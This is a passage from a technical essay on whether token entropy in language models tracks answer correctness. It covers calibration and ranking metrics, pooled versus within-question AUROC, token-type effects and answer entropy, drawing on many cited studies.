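The link between error and length is fairly loose. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues gave models sets of mathematics questions with one token budget for each whole set. Models used more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation fell from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with twenty. Fan and colleagues concluded that models keep going once they have started a difficult problem, rather than allocating more tokens to it in advance. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three older reasoning models wrote more as puzzles became more complex, until they reached a point where they failed and wrote less. They therefore made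 more errors on the hardest puzzles while using less energy.

The energy used per token varies too. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on different numbers and found that power consumption varied by up to 67% (*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*). A fixed number of operations therefore does not guarantee fixed energy use, though the experiment does not link the variation to error.

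Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation, ties energy use more directly to entropy. A small model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Rejected tokens waste energy. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) split ten benchmarks into halves by the main model's entropy. With one drafting method, each check produced 5.4 tokens on the low-entropy half and 3.9 on the high-entropy half. Ma and colleagues found that a drafter for a coding model saved 51% of the energy on code but increased energy use on conversation.

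That link is not universal either. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) found only weak correlations between entropy and acceptance, from −0.20 to −0.15. The chat domain had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate.

Whether any of this counts as energetic coupling depends on how one reads ∂E/∂ε > 0. If it means that wrong answers use more energy on average, some current systems probably meet it on some tasks. If it means that making an answer wrong, with everything else held fixed, would raise the energy used, no fixed model meets it, but neither would people. Someone who is mistaken about the capital of Australia uses no extra energy until evidence of the mistake turns up. The same ambiguity between a statistical link and a direct input undermined the original theorem.

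### A model that learns while deployed

A model that keeps updating its weights in response to feedback has informational coupling. In standard training, the size of the correction to each logit depends on the gap between the model's probability for that token and the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the gap is 0.01 when the likelier token is correct and 0.99 when it is not, so a mistake produces a correction 99 times as large.

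The computer performs the same multiplications in both cases, so there is little reason to expect that processing the larger error uses more energy. Ordinary training therefore has informational coupling but generally lacks energetic coupling. Since language models acquire their abilities through training, a system does not seem to need energetic coupling to learn from its mistakes.

### Does the definition of "state" settle the matter?

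If a model's state means its weights, a fixed-weight model cannot have informational coupling, because its weights do not change in response to error or anything else. The claim is then true by definition, and would hold even for a fixed model that detected and corrected all its mistakes.

Gamal Eldin's abstract refers to the "physical state" of the system, which would normally include much more than the weights. As a model generates text, the hardware stores intermediate results for each token, which the model uses to compute later tokens. If the model writes "this gives a negative mass, so there must be a sign error", that sentence becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Under this broader definition, an error can change the model's state in this way only if the model detects it.

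An experiment with fixed weights also found that a signal of uncertainty can affect behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They took the difference between the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained less often when they added this difference to its activations on other questions, and more often when they subtracted it.

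Kumaran and colleagues did not manipulate token entropy itself, which researchers calculate from the model's output. Entropy may well be "causally inert", but the probabilities it summarises are much less likely to be, because they determine which token comes next, and related signals inside the model influence whether it answers at all.

Defining a model's state as its weights does identify a real limitation. A correction made during one conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it. But this follows from the fixed weights alone, without a theorem about softmax or an appeal to thermodynamics.

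### Planck and the argument about abductive leaps

In August 2026, Balani and Panda used the original theorem in a debate about scientific discovery. Zahavy (2026) had argued in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models cannot perform abduction, which means inventing a new hypothesis to explain a surprising result. Deduction draws out the consequences of known rules, and induction finds rules in repeated observations. Zahavy held that, beyond these, Einstein needed thought experiments grounded in physical sensation to reach general relativity, and that language models have no equivalent.

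Balani and Panda proposed a different missing ingredient. Their example is Max Planck's work in 1900 on the radiation given off by hot bodies. Classical physics implied that the total energy of this radiation was infinite. Planck solved this without imagining any bodily experience, by proposing that energy is exchanged only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant.

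According to Balani and Panda, Planck could not have reached the idea by induction, because he already had a formula that fitted the data, or by deduction, because the classical premises led validly to the infinite result. They argue that he gave up those premises because the penalty for keeping them had become too great. They generalize this into a criterion, written ∂E/∂ε > 0, that a system can generate a genuinely new axiom only if some internal penalty rises with its error. To show that language models fail this criterion, they cite the softmax decoupling theorem and treat the flat entropy in Gamal Eldin's experiments as an empirical sign of decoupling. They limit the argument to the physical sciences and say only that the missing ingredient "may" lie here.

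The November revision removes much of that support. Gamal Eldin no longer holds that entropy must be the same for familiar and unfamiliar contexts. Flat entropy is also no longer a sign of decoupling, because on the revised account a decoupled model's entropy could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. One of Balani and Panda's proposed tests has the same weakness, because they predict that a coupled system's uncertainty would track its accuracy, but a decoupled system's could too.

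Balani and Panda can still cite the revised paper for the claim that a model's errors do not affect its energy use. The softmax theorem does not prove this claim, because the theorem is about entropy, and the evidence on reasoning length and speculative decoding makes it doubtful as a claim about averages. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that abductive questions that took people longer also led the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to write more reasoning tokens, even after adjusting for question length.

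A deeper problem with the criterion, which the revision does not address, is that "cost" changes meaning during the argument. The infinite energy in Planck's case was a prediction of classical theory, not energy Planck spent thinking. Balani and Panda also point to the professional and personal costs Ludwig Boltzmann bore for defending the existence of atoms, which were not energy costs of computation either. The history may show that scientists abandon a theory when its failures become intolerable, but it does not show that a larger error has to use more energy.

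Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, offers a possible counterexample to the broader claim that models cannot perform abduction. A multimodal model received a figure from research on gravitational waves. It proposed, and then verified, that the central mathematical structure in that work was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from the bending of light. Farmer presents this as evidence that models can make such a step, not that they can make it reliably. The step connects two existing structures without introducing a new axiom, so Balani and Panda could accept the result and keep their criterion, which they have not yet tested.

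## Three senses in which entropy can track correctness

Gamal Eldin now leaves it to experiment whether entropy tracks correctness. An experiment can ask this in three ways:

- Do groups of tasks with lower accuracy have higher average entropy?
- Do the questions that a model usually gets wrong have higher entropy than those it usually gets right?
- When a model answers one question several times, do its wrong answers have higher entropy than its right ones?

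Entropy can track correctness in one of these senses but not another, even for the same model and the same responses, and each sense matters for a different decision. A company that wants to know whether a model can handle a new kind of work needs a signal that differs between groups of tasks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro use entropy this way, to estimate accuracy on benchmarks that their classifier has not seen. A teacher who has one answer to each of 200 questions, and time to check 20 of them, needs a signal that differs between questions. A program that generates ten answers to a question and keeps one needs a signal that differs between those ten. Gamal Eldin's published results compare only groups.

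### Ranking answers and ranking questions

For single answers, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has lower entropy, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three correct answers have mean entropies of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 nats, and two incorrect answers have 0.20 and 0.40. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The correct answer has lower entropy in five of them (all but 0.30 against 0.20), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation would give 1 and random guessing would give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to have lower entropy than correct ones.

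An AUROC well above 0.5 can still be of limited use. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and this share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

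AUROC also needs a reasonable number of errors. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives no AUROC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one of its two question sets, because the models made too few errors.

When a model answers the same question many times, it has an accuracy on that question, such as 70%. To compare questions, researchers can use the concordance index, or C-index. Among all pairs of questions with different accuracies, it is the fraction in which the question with higher accuracy has the better average score, which for entropy means the lower one. Suppose a model has accuracies of 90%, 50% and 20% on three questions, with average entropies of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.18 nats. Entropy orders the 90% question correctly against both others but reverses the other two, so the C-index is 2/3, or 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

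### Calibration is a separate property

Unlike AUROC and the C-index, which depend only on the order of the scores, calibration depends on their values. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% chance of being right, on 90% of those to which it assigns 90%, and so on.

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.90 in 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 0.65 in another 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

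To measure calibration error, one must first convert an entropy, such as 0.17 nats, into a probability of being correct, for example by fitting a curve to answers already marked right or wrong. AUROC needs no such conversion, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to compare confidence scores whose numerical scales are unreliable.

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If half of a model's answers are right, and it assigns 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one, the AUROC is 1 but the ECE is 0.45. In a milder case from the rheumatology study, the confidence of the model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331, because the model was far too confident overall. This kind of fault is often easy to repair with a new conversion that lowers all the probabilities without changing their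 order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Confidence that is calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones is harder to fix than the reverse. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked small Qwen2.5 models how confident they were, and separately sampled ten answers to each question to measure how much they agreed. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than agreement (0.033 against 0.068). But its resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, was half as high (0.032 against 0.064). Stated confidence looked well calibrated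 mainly because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses the similar term "entropy calibration" to mean that a model's entropy over the text it generates matches its log loss on human text, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to that text. A model could meet that standard even if its entropy did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

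### What nearly flat means allow

Gamal Eldin's group averages seem to suggest that entropy is a poor guide to single answers. A simple model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation based on *REWIND*, that a group's mean entropy changes only with its mix of right and wrong answers. Then:

difference between group means = (average for wrong answers − average for right answers) × difference in accuracy

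In the GPT-4o-mini replication, mean entropy rose by 0.0137 nats between the Easy and Hard groups while accuracy fell by 33.2 percentage points. The entropy gap between wrong and right answers would therefore be 0.0137 / 0.332, or about 0.041 nats. This is three times the shift in mean entropy because only a third of the answers changed from right to wrong.

How well a gap of 0.041 nats separates individual answers depends on how much entropy varies among right answers and among wrong ones. Gamal Eldin has not published this spread for GPT-4o-mini. If both kinds of answer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation s, then

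AUROC = Φ(gap / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 is there because each comparison involves two answers, which both vary. Assuming that s is 0.05 nats, the AUROC is Φ(0.041 / 0.071) = Φ(0.58), or about 0.72. A group mean that hardly moves is therefore compatible with an error signal about as good as many in the literature.

The result is sensitive to the assumed spread, s. With s = 0.03 the AUROC would be 0.83, and with s = 0.10 it would be 0.61. In the Llama experiments, the standard deviation within a group ranged from 0.009 to 0.120 nats, so s = 0.05 is no more than plausible. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues directly measured a similar AUROC, 0.68, for GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K.

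The Medium group does not fit this simple model, however. The same calculation for each pair of groups gives three incompatible gaps:

| Groups compared | Change in mean entropy (nats) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Implied gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to Hard | +0.0137 | 33.2 | +0.041 |
| Easy to Medium | −0.0054 | 13.1 | −0.041 |
| Medium to Hard | +0.0191 | 20.1 | +0.095 |

The Easy and Medium groups alone would suggest that wrong answers have lower entropy than right ones. Something other than correctness must be changing the averages, probably the kind of text that each set of problems calls for. The 0.72 therefore illustrates what is possible when the averages are flat, and does not estimate how well GPT-4o-mini's entropy tracks correctness.

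Once the text can differ between groups, two groups could have the same mean entropy even though entropy separates every right answer from every wrong one. Suppose that in one group 90% of answers are right, with an entropy of 0.16 nats for right answers and 0.26 for wrong ones. In another group 50% are right, and the values are 0.12 and 0.22. Both groups average 0.17 nats, yet every right answer has lower entropy than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Conversely, one group may have much higher entropy than another because its solutions contain more prose, while entropy doesn't predict which answers in either group are right.

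Calibration suffers when mean entropy is nearly the same on Easy and Hard problems. Suppose someone fits a curve on the Easy problems to convert entropy into a probability of being right. With the gap and spread assumed above, the curve would predict an average accuracy of about 94% on the Hard problems. The true figure is 62%, so anyone relying on the probabilities would expect far too few errors, even though entropy might still rank the Hard answers fairly well.

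### Between questions and within them

Zhou and colleagues tested the other two comparisons on the same set of responses. They gave five open-weight reasoning models the 30 questions in AIME 2024, the 30 in AIME 2025 and the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 512 times at a temperature of 0.6, for about 660,000 responses in all. They then calculated four scores for each response, averaged over all its tokens: negative entropy, maximum log probability, self-certainty and the logit gap between the first- and twentieth-ranked tokens.

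The cross-question C-index measures how well a score ranks questions by the model's accuracy on them. The within-question AUROC measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong answers to the same question, averaged over the questions that have both. The table gives the results for two of the scores, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Negative entropy, within | Negative entropy, cross | Logit gap, within | Logit gap, cross |
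|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.499 | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.502 | 0.643 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.666 | 0.774 | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.482 | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.510 | 0.632 | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Self-certainty averaged 0.615 and 0.733, about the same as the logit gap. Maximum log probability averaged 0.528 and 0.659, close to entropy. The cross-question figure, given second here, was higher in all 60 combinations of model, question set and score, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34.

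The within-question average for entropy, 0.532, is above chance (0.5) only because of Gemma 4-E4B. The other four models average 0.498, so if one of them answers a question ten times, keeping the answer with the lowest mean entropy is about as good as picking one at random.

A model's output distribution can contain some information about which answers are right even when entropy does not track correctness. On the same Qwen3-8B responses, the logit gap had an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.499 for entropy. The logit gap depends on how improbable the lower-ranked tokens are, which has little effect on entropy. In a separate set of responses, even the gap between the first and third tokens had an AUROC of 0.635 for this model.

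Part of the cross-question advantage comes from questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. These questions often have no within-question AUROC because their answers are all right or all wrong. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the 865 of 1,290 model-question combinations that had both right and wrong answers. The C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666 for the logit gap and from 0.664 to 0.608 for entropy. Entropy's cross-question advantage remained statistically clear on average, but the logit gap's did not. For Gemma 4-26B the order reversed, with a C-index of 0.405 for entropy, though that result is very uncertain.

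### Why a pooled AUROC can mislead

Many studies pool the answers to all questions and report a single AUROC. Zhou and colleagues use two imaginary questions, each answered ten times, to show what this can hide. The model gets the easier question right nine times, and all ten answers score 1. It gets the harder one right once, and all ten score 0.

There are ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs:

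- In 81 pairs, a right answer to the easy question beats a wrong answer to the hard one.
- In 1 pair, the right answer to the hard question loses to the wrong answer to the easy one.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question and tie, which counts as 9 wins.

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each question, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score.

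Real data behave in much the same way, since most pairs combine answers to different questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

pooled AUROC = λ × same-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × different-question AUROC

where λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' data, λ averaged just under 1%, because 99.05% of pairs came from different questions. Entropy ranked 50.9% of same-question pairs correctly and 70.9% of different-question pairs, and the pooled AUROC was 0.707. (The 50.9% differs from the earlier 0.532 because it gives every pair equal weight, instead of every question.) Someone who saw only the 0.707 might reasonably conclude that entropy was a decent way to choose between answers.

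Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct. He scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers to mathematics problems by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. This score doesn't depend on the answer itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict success from the first four tokens of a response. Its AUROC was 0.849 when answers to all problems were pooled, but 0.496 when answers to the same problem were compared.

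*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) states that when different groups of tasks are pooled, any score that tends to be better on easier groups will rank many pairs from different groups correctly, even if it cannot rank answers within any group.

When a study has only one response per question, λ is zero and the within-question AUROC cannot be measured. This applies to the analysis Gamal Eldin has promised for the GPT-4o-mini data, which has one response to each of 1,000 problems per group. An AUROC for each group would show whether entropy is higher on the problems the model got wrong, but not whether a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right answer to the same problem would.

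A signal of difficulty is still useful. The teacher with 200 answers has good reason to check a high-entropy answer, whether the question was hard or the model made a bad attempt at an easy one. The difference matters when someone has to choose between answers to the same question.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sampled many answers to each question and took a vote, giving more weight to answers in which the model was more confident. They point out that confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help such a vote. If every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05, all the answers to a given question get equal weight.

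Their results, averaged over nine models and four datasets, show the same conflict. Asking the model to say yes or no to whether its answer was correct gave the lowest ECE, 0.005, but picked the right answer from a same-question pair only 52.2% of the time. Using the probability the model gave to "yes" had an ECE of 0.030 and picked the right answer 62.3% of the time. Ten answers weighted by this probability were as accurate as about 19 in an ordinary vote, compared with about 11 when weighted by the plain yes or no.

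### Words, digits and word endings

Entropy also varies with the kind of text, whether or not the answer is right. Zhou and colleagues sorted the roughly 6.6 billion tokens in their responses by the characters they contained. Tokens made of ordinary letters had an average entropy of 0.54 nats, compared with 0.24 for punctuation and formatting, 0.16 for mathematical symbols and 0.05 for digits. The four categories ranked in the same order of certainty for every model and every score.

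These differences are large compared with the shifts in Gamal Eldin's data. If 3 in every 100 tokens changed from letters to digits, mean entropy would fall by 0.03 × (0.54 − 0.05), or about 0.015 nats, which is more than the difference between the Easy and Hard groups. The 0.54 and 0.05 figures come from other models, and nobody has published the mix of tokens in GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Still, a small change in that mix could easily hide a real error signal or create a false one. It could also explain the low entropy of the Medium group.

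Entropy also depends on a token's position within a word. In two-token words, the first token had an average entropy of 0.45 nats and the second 0.05. The start of a word usually leaves only one sensible way to finish it. These endings lower a response's mean entropy but provide little evidence about its reasoning.

Leaving such tokens out helped very little. Dropping digits and a small residual category raised entropy's within-question AUROC by 0.008 on average, and keeping only the first token of each split word or number raised it by 0.001. Giving the four main kinds of token equal weight helped somewhat more. For most models it improved the logit gap on both measures, and for Qwen3-8B it raised the C-index from 0.767 to 0.807.

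Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested more directly whether such scores respond to reasoning. They had three models answer each question ten times and used entropy, self-certainty or average log probability to pick one answer. Then they recalculated the scores for each step with the earlier steps hidden from the model. If the scores reflected how well the steps followed from one another, this should have made the chosen answers much less accurate. On average, accuracy fell only slightly, though one model dropped from 52% to 45% on GPQA-Diamond.

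Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly measure local fluency. That fits the differences between kinds of token, but the small drop may have another cause. If choosing between answers by entropy is barely better than chance to begin with, as it was for most of Zhou and colleagues' models, disrupting the entropy cannot lower accuracy much.

### Early signs of difficulty, later signs of error

Averaging over a whole response also mixes information from different stages of the solution. Zhou and colleagues compared the first and last 1,000 tokens with the full response. For the logit gap, the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions almost as well as the full response (C-index 0.723 against 0.740), but were no better than chance for choosing between answers to the same question (AUROC 0.500). For choosing between answers, the last 1,000 tokens reached an AUROC of 0.626, slightly better than the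 full response at 0.615.

A model's opening lines depend mainly on the question, which is the same for every attempt. The attempts diverge later, and a mistake can affect the probabilities only after the model has made it or come close to making it.

The choice of window made more difference for entropy. Entropy over the first 1,000 tokens had a C-index of 0.708, compared with 0.664 over the full response, and using the last 1,000 tokens raised the within-question AUROC from 0.532 to 0.589. Much of entropy's poor performance in the main comparison therefore comes from averaging over the full response. Even so, an AUROC of 0.589 is weak, and a shorter window did not always help. For Gemma 4-26B, the logit gap did worse over the last 1,000 tokens than over the full response.

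The late signal extends beyond the final answer. Removing the answer from the last 1,000 tokens left the logit gap's AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.628. The answer tokens alone gave 0.633, and the last 5% of the response gave 0.651, the highest of any window.

Zhou and colleagues used both findings in a voting method. It keeps generating responses to a question until 32 have a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has generated 256 in total. Hard questions therefore tend to get more attempts. It then takes a vote, giving more weight to responses with a large logit gap over their last 500 tokens.

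Even when certainty scores rank right responses above wrong ones, weighting votes by those scores may not change the result. If four of five responses agree on a wrong answer and score 1 each, and the only right response scores 2, the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. In tests, however, the method reached an accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a simple majority of 256 responses, and used 82% fewer tokens. Most of that saving comes from generating fewer responses, since a simple majority of 32 reached 78.3% with even fewer tokens. Compared with that smaller vote, the certainty scores added a little over one percentage point of accuracy.

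## What an average over tokens keeps and loses

Mean entropy gives every token in a response the same weight. Entropy may be high where a model chooses a method and low where it carries the method out, but the tokens involved in the choice count no more than the brackets and word endings that follow. Averaging can therefore hide high entropy at the choices that decide whether an answer is right.

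### Five uncertain tokens in 300

Suppose a 300-token solution contains five tokens at which the model makes an important choice, such as a formula or the sign of a term. On a familiar problem, the model's output has almost no entropy at those five tokens. On an unfamiliar one, entropy rises by 1 nat at each of them, more than the entropy of a fair coin toss (0.693 nats), and stays the same at the other 295. Mean entropy then rises by 5 × 1 / 300, or about 0.017 nats.

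The differences that Gamal Eldin called flat are about this size, at 0.011 nats for the 70B Llama model and at most 0.019 for GPT-4o-mini. Entropy could therefore still have been high at a few points in each hard solution. In a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, the same five tokens would raise the mean by only 0.0005 nats.

### The entropy of a whole response

A standard result in information theory, the chain rule, gives the exact relationship between token entropies and uncertainty about the whole response. The probability of a response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

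−log p(y) = Σ_t −log p(y_t | question, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Now average both sides over all the responses the model might write, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. On the right, the average of −log p for the next token, given the text so far, is the token entropy H_t. Therefore

H(response) = E[Σ_t H_t]

where E is the average over sampled responses. The sum for a single response is only an estimate of the left side. The rule also requires entropies over the full vocabulary, at the temperature used for sampling.

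A response contains its final answer, so anyone who knows the response knows the answer too. The total therefore splits into two parts:

H(response) = H(answer) + H(response | answer)

The expected sum of token entropies equals the entropy of the answer plus the entropy among responses that reach the same answer, which includes differences in wording, notation and method. The second term cannot be negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the entropy of the answer.

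The bound is very loose. At GPT-4o-mini's mean entropy of about 0.17 nats per token, a 300-token response would have a total entropy of about 51 nats, equal to that of a uniform choice among more than 10²² responses. A model that gives ten answers equal probability has an answer entropy of only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the variety of responses for each answer stayed the same, going from certainty to a ten-way tie would raise mean entropy by 2.3 / 300, or less than 0.008 nats per token.

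Adding up the token entropies instead of averaging them does not separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer. Suppose one model writes "So" or "Hence" with equal probability and then always answers 7, while another always writes "So" and then answers 7 or 9 with equal probability. Both have a total entropy of 0.693 nats over two tokens, but only the second model's answer varies.

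### When hard problems get longer responses

Dividing by length removes a further difference. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Tokens | Mean entropy (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 200 | 0.17 | 34 |
| Hard problem | 600 | 0.17 | 102 |
| Hard problem, followed by 600 tokens of repetition at 0.01 nats each | 1,200 | 0.09 | 108 |

The first two responses have the same mean, but the total is three times as large for the hard problem. In the last row, the model repeats itself, and the mean nearly halves while the total rises slightly.

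Harder problems tend to get longer responses. Guo (2025) reports in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* that Qwen2.5-32B averaged 1,306 tokens on MATH's algebra problems and got 95% correct. On intermediate algebra, it averaged 1,860 tokens and got 63% correct. If mean entropy per token were the same in both subjects, total entropy per response would be 42% higher in intermediate algebra.

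A larger total is still not proof of more doubt about the answer, since every extra sentence adds to it.

### The tokens where reasoning branches

Entropy is very unevenly distributed within a response. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B answer AIME questions at a temperature of 1 and collected more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while 20% were above 0.672 nats.

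These figures imply that the most uncertain fifth of the tokens contributed at least 0.2 × 0.672, or 0.134 nats, to the mean. The most certain half contributed at most 0.005 nats. Mean entropy therefore mostly reflects a minority of uncertain tokens, but many of them have little to do with the answer.

The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "suppose" and "because", which tend to connect parts of the reasoning or introduce an assumption. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can go in different directions from there. But a fork doesn't necessarily affect the answer. "Thus" and "so" may lead to the same next line, while "suppose x is even" and "suppose x is prime" probably don't.

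Wang and colleagues tested whether forks affect accuracy by changing the temperature only at tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats, or only at tokens below that threshold. Lowering it at the forks reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense. They also tried updating models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy during reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when it was updated on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 percentage points higher on AIME 2025.

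High entropy at a token where the reasoning could branch is often useful because it lets the model explore alternatives. It is therefore an ambiguous warning sign, since a response may contain many uncertain tokens either because the model has no workable approach or because it has several reasonable ones.

Dilution seems not to be the mean's only problem, since averaging over just the most uncertain tokens did not fix it in one test. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, compared entropy measures on 512 responses by Qwen3-14B to each AIME 2025 problem. Neither the mean over all tokens nor the mean over the 0.5% with the highest entropy distinguished good responses from bad ones. The sum over that 0.5% did, and more clearly than the sum over all tokens.

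Length probably explains much of that result. The sum is the average over the top 0.5% of tokens multiplied by the number of those tokens, and that number depends only on length. A 20,000-token response has 100 such tokens, and a 10,000-token response has 50. Since the average did not distinguish the responses, the sum must have distinguished them largely through the number of tokens.

Li and colleagues also interpret a high sum as a sign of *better* reasoning, because they take it to mean that the response got through more difficult forks. They used the sum to choose training examples for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the 20% of examples with the highest sums gave an average score of 31.3% on seven sets of competition problems, compared with 23.9% for a random 20%. Choosing the longest examples gave 29.1%, about 70% of that gain.

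### Entropy where an error begins

A more direct approach is to find the point where a solution goes wrong and measure entropy there. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and problems from AIME and the easier American Mathematics Competitions. They split each trace at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, with people checking its judgments. They defined a failure as beginning where an invalid segment follows a valid one.

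Average token entropy rose sharply in the segment where the failure began, and invalid segments had higher entropy than valid ones overall. But the spike covers only a small part of the response. If a response has 100 segments of equal length, each averaging 0.30 nats, and one rises to 0.90, the mean for the whole response rises only to 0.306.

This is evidence that token entropy contains local information about errors that the mean largely loses. However, the result comes from a single small model and does not show how reliably spikes identify errors. That also depends on how often entropy spikes in valid segments, and forks make such false alarms likely.

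More than 85% of the failures began in the first 30% of the trace, partly because incorrect traces ran longer. An error at token 1,000 falls within the first 30% of a 4,000-token trace but halfway through a 2,000-token one. The length of these traces also helps reconcile the result with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the first 1,000 tokens do not separate right from wrong answers to the same question, since 30% of a long trace can extend well beyond 1,000 tokens.

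Zhu and colleagues then had the model continue several times from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. The model was able to solve those problems from that point, but its original continuation had gone wrong.

### Measuring uncertainty about the answer

Several studies avoid the problem of wording by measuring uncertainty about the final answer while the model is still reasoning. This quantity, answer entropy, is the entropy of the distribution over final answers given the question and the reasoning so far. (Semantic entropy applies a similar idea to complete answers.) The usual method is to pause the model after each step, have it finish the solution several times and count how often each answer appears. If five continuations end in 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, the estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the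 answer entropy is 0.500 nats.

A fall in answer entropy is not by itself evidence of correctness. When a model samples its trace and the continuations in the same way, answer entropy averaged over many traces never rises from one step to the next, because extra context cannot increase average uncertainty. It reaches zero once the model has written its answer, right or wrong. Entropy can still rise within a single trace, and it may fall sooner or more smoothly in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

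Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, set out what else has to be true for falling answer entropy to indicate progress. They use two quantities for each reasoning step:

- δ is the fall in answer entropy, or how much surer the model has become.
- Δ* is the rise in the log probability of the correct answer.

Neither δ nor Δ* determines the sign of the other. Suppose a step changes the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.1 and that of a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.9. Answer entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so δ is positive, while Δ* is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The paper's title assumes that Δ* is positive on average over the steps where δ is positive.

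Testing this at every step would have taken too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used a correlation as a substitute. At several points in each trace, they measured answer entropy and the negative log probability of the correct answer, then correlated the two. A positive correlation means the model tends to become surer as the correct answer becomes more likely.

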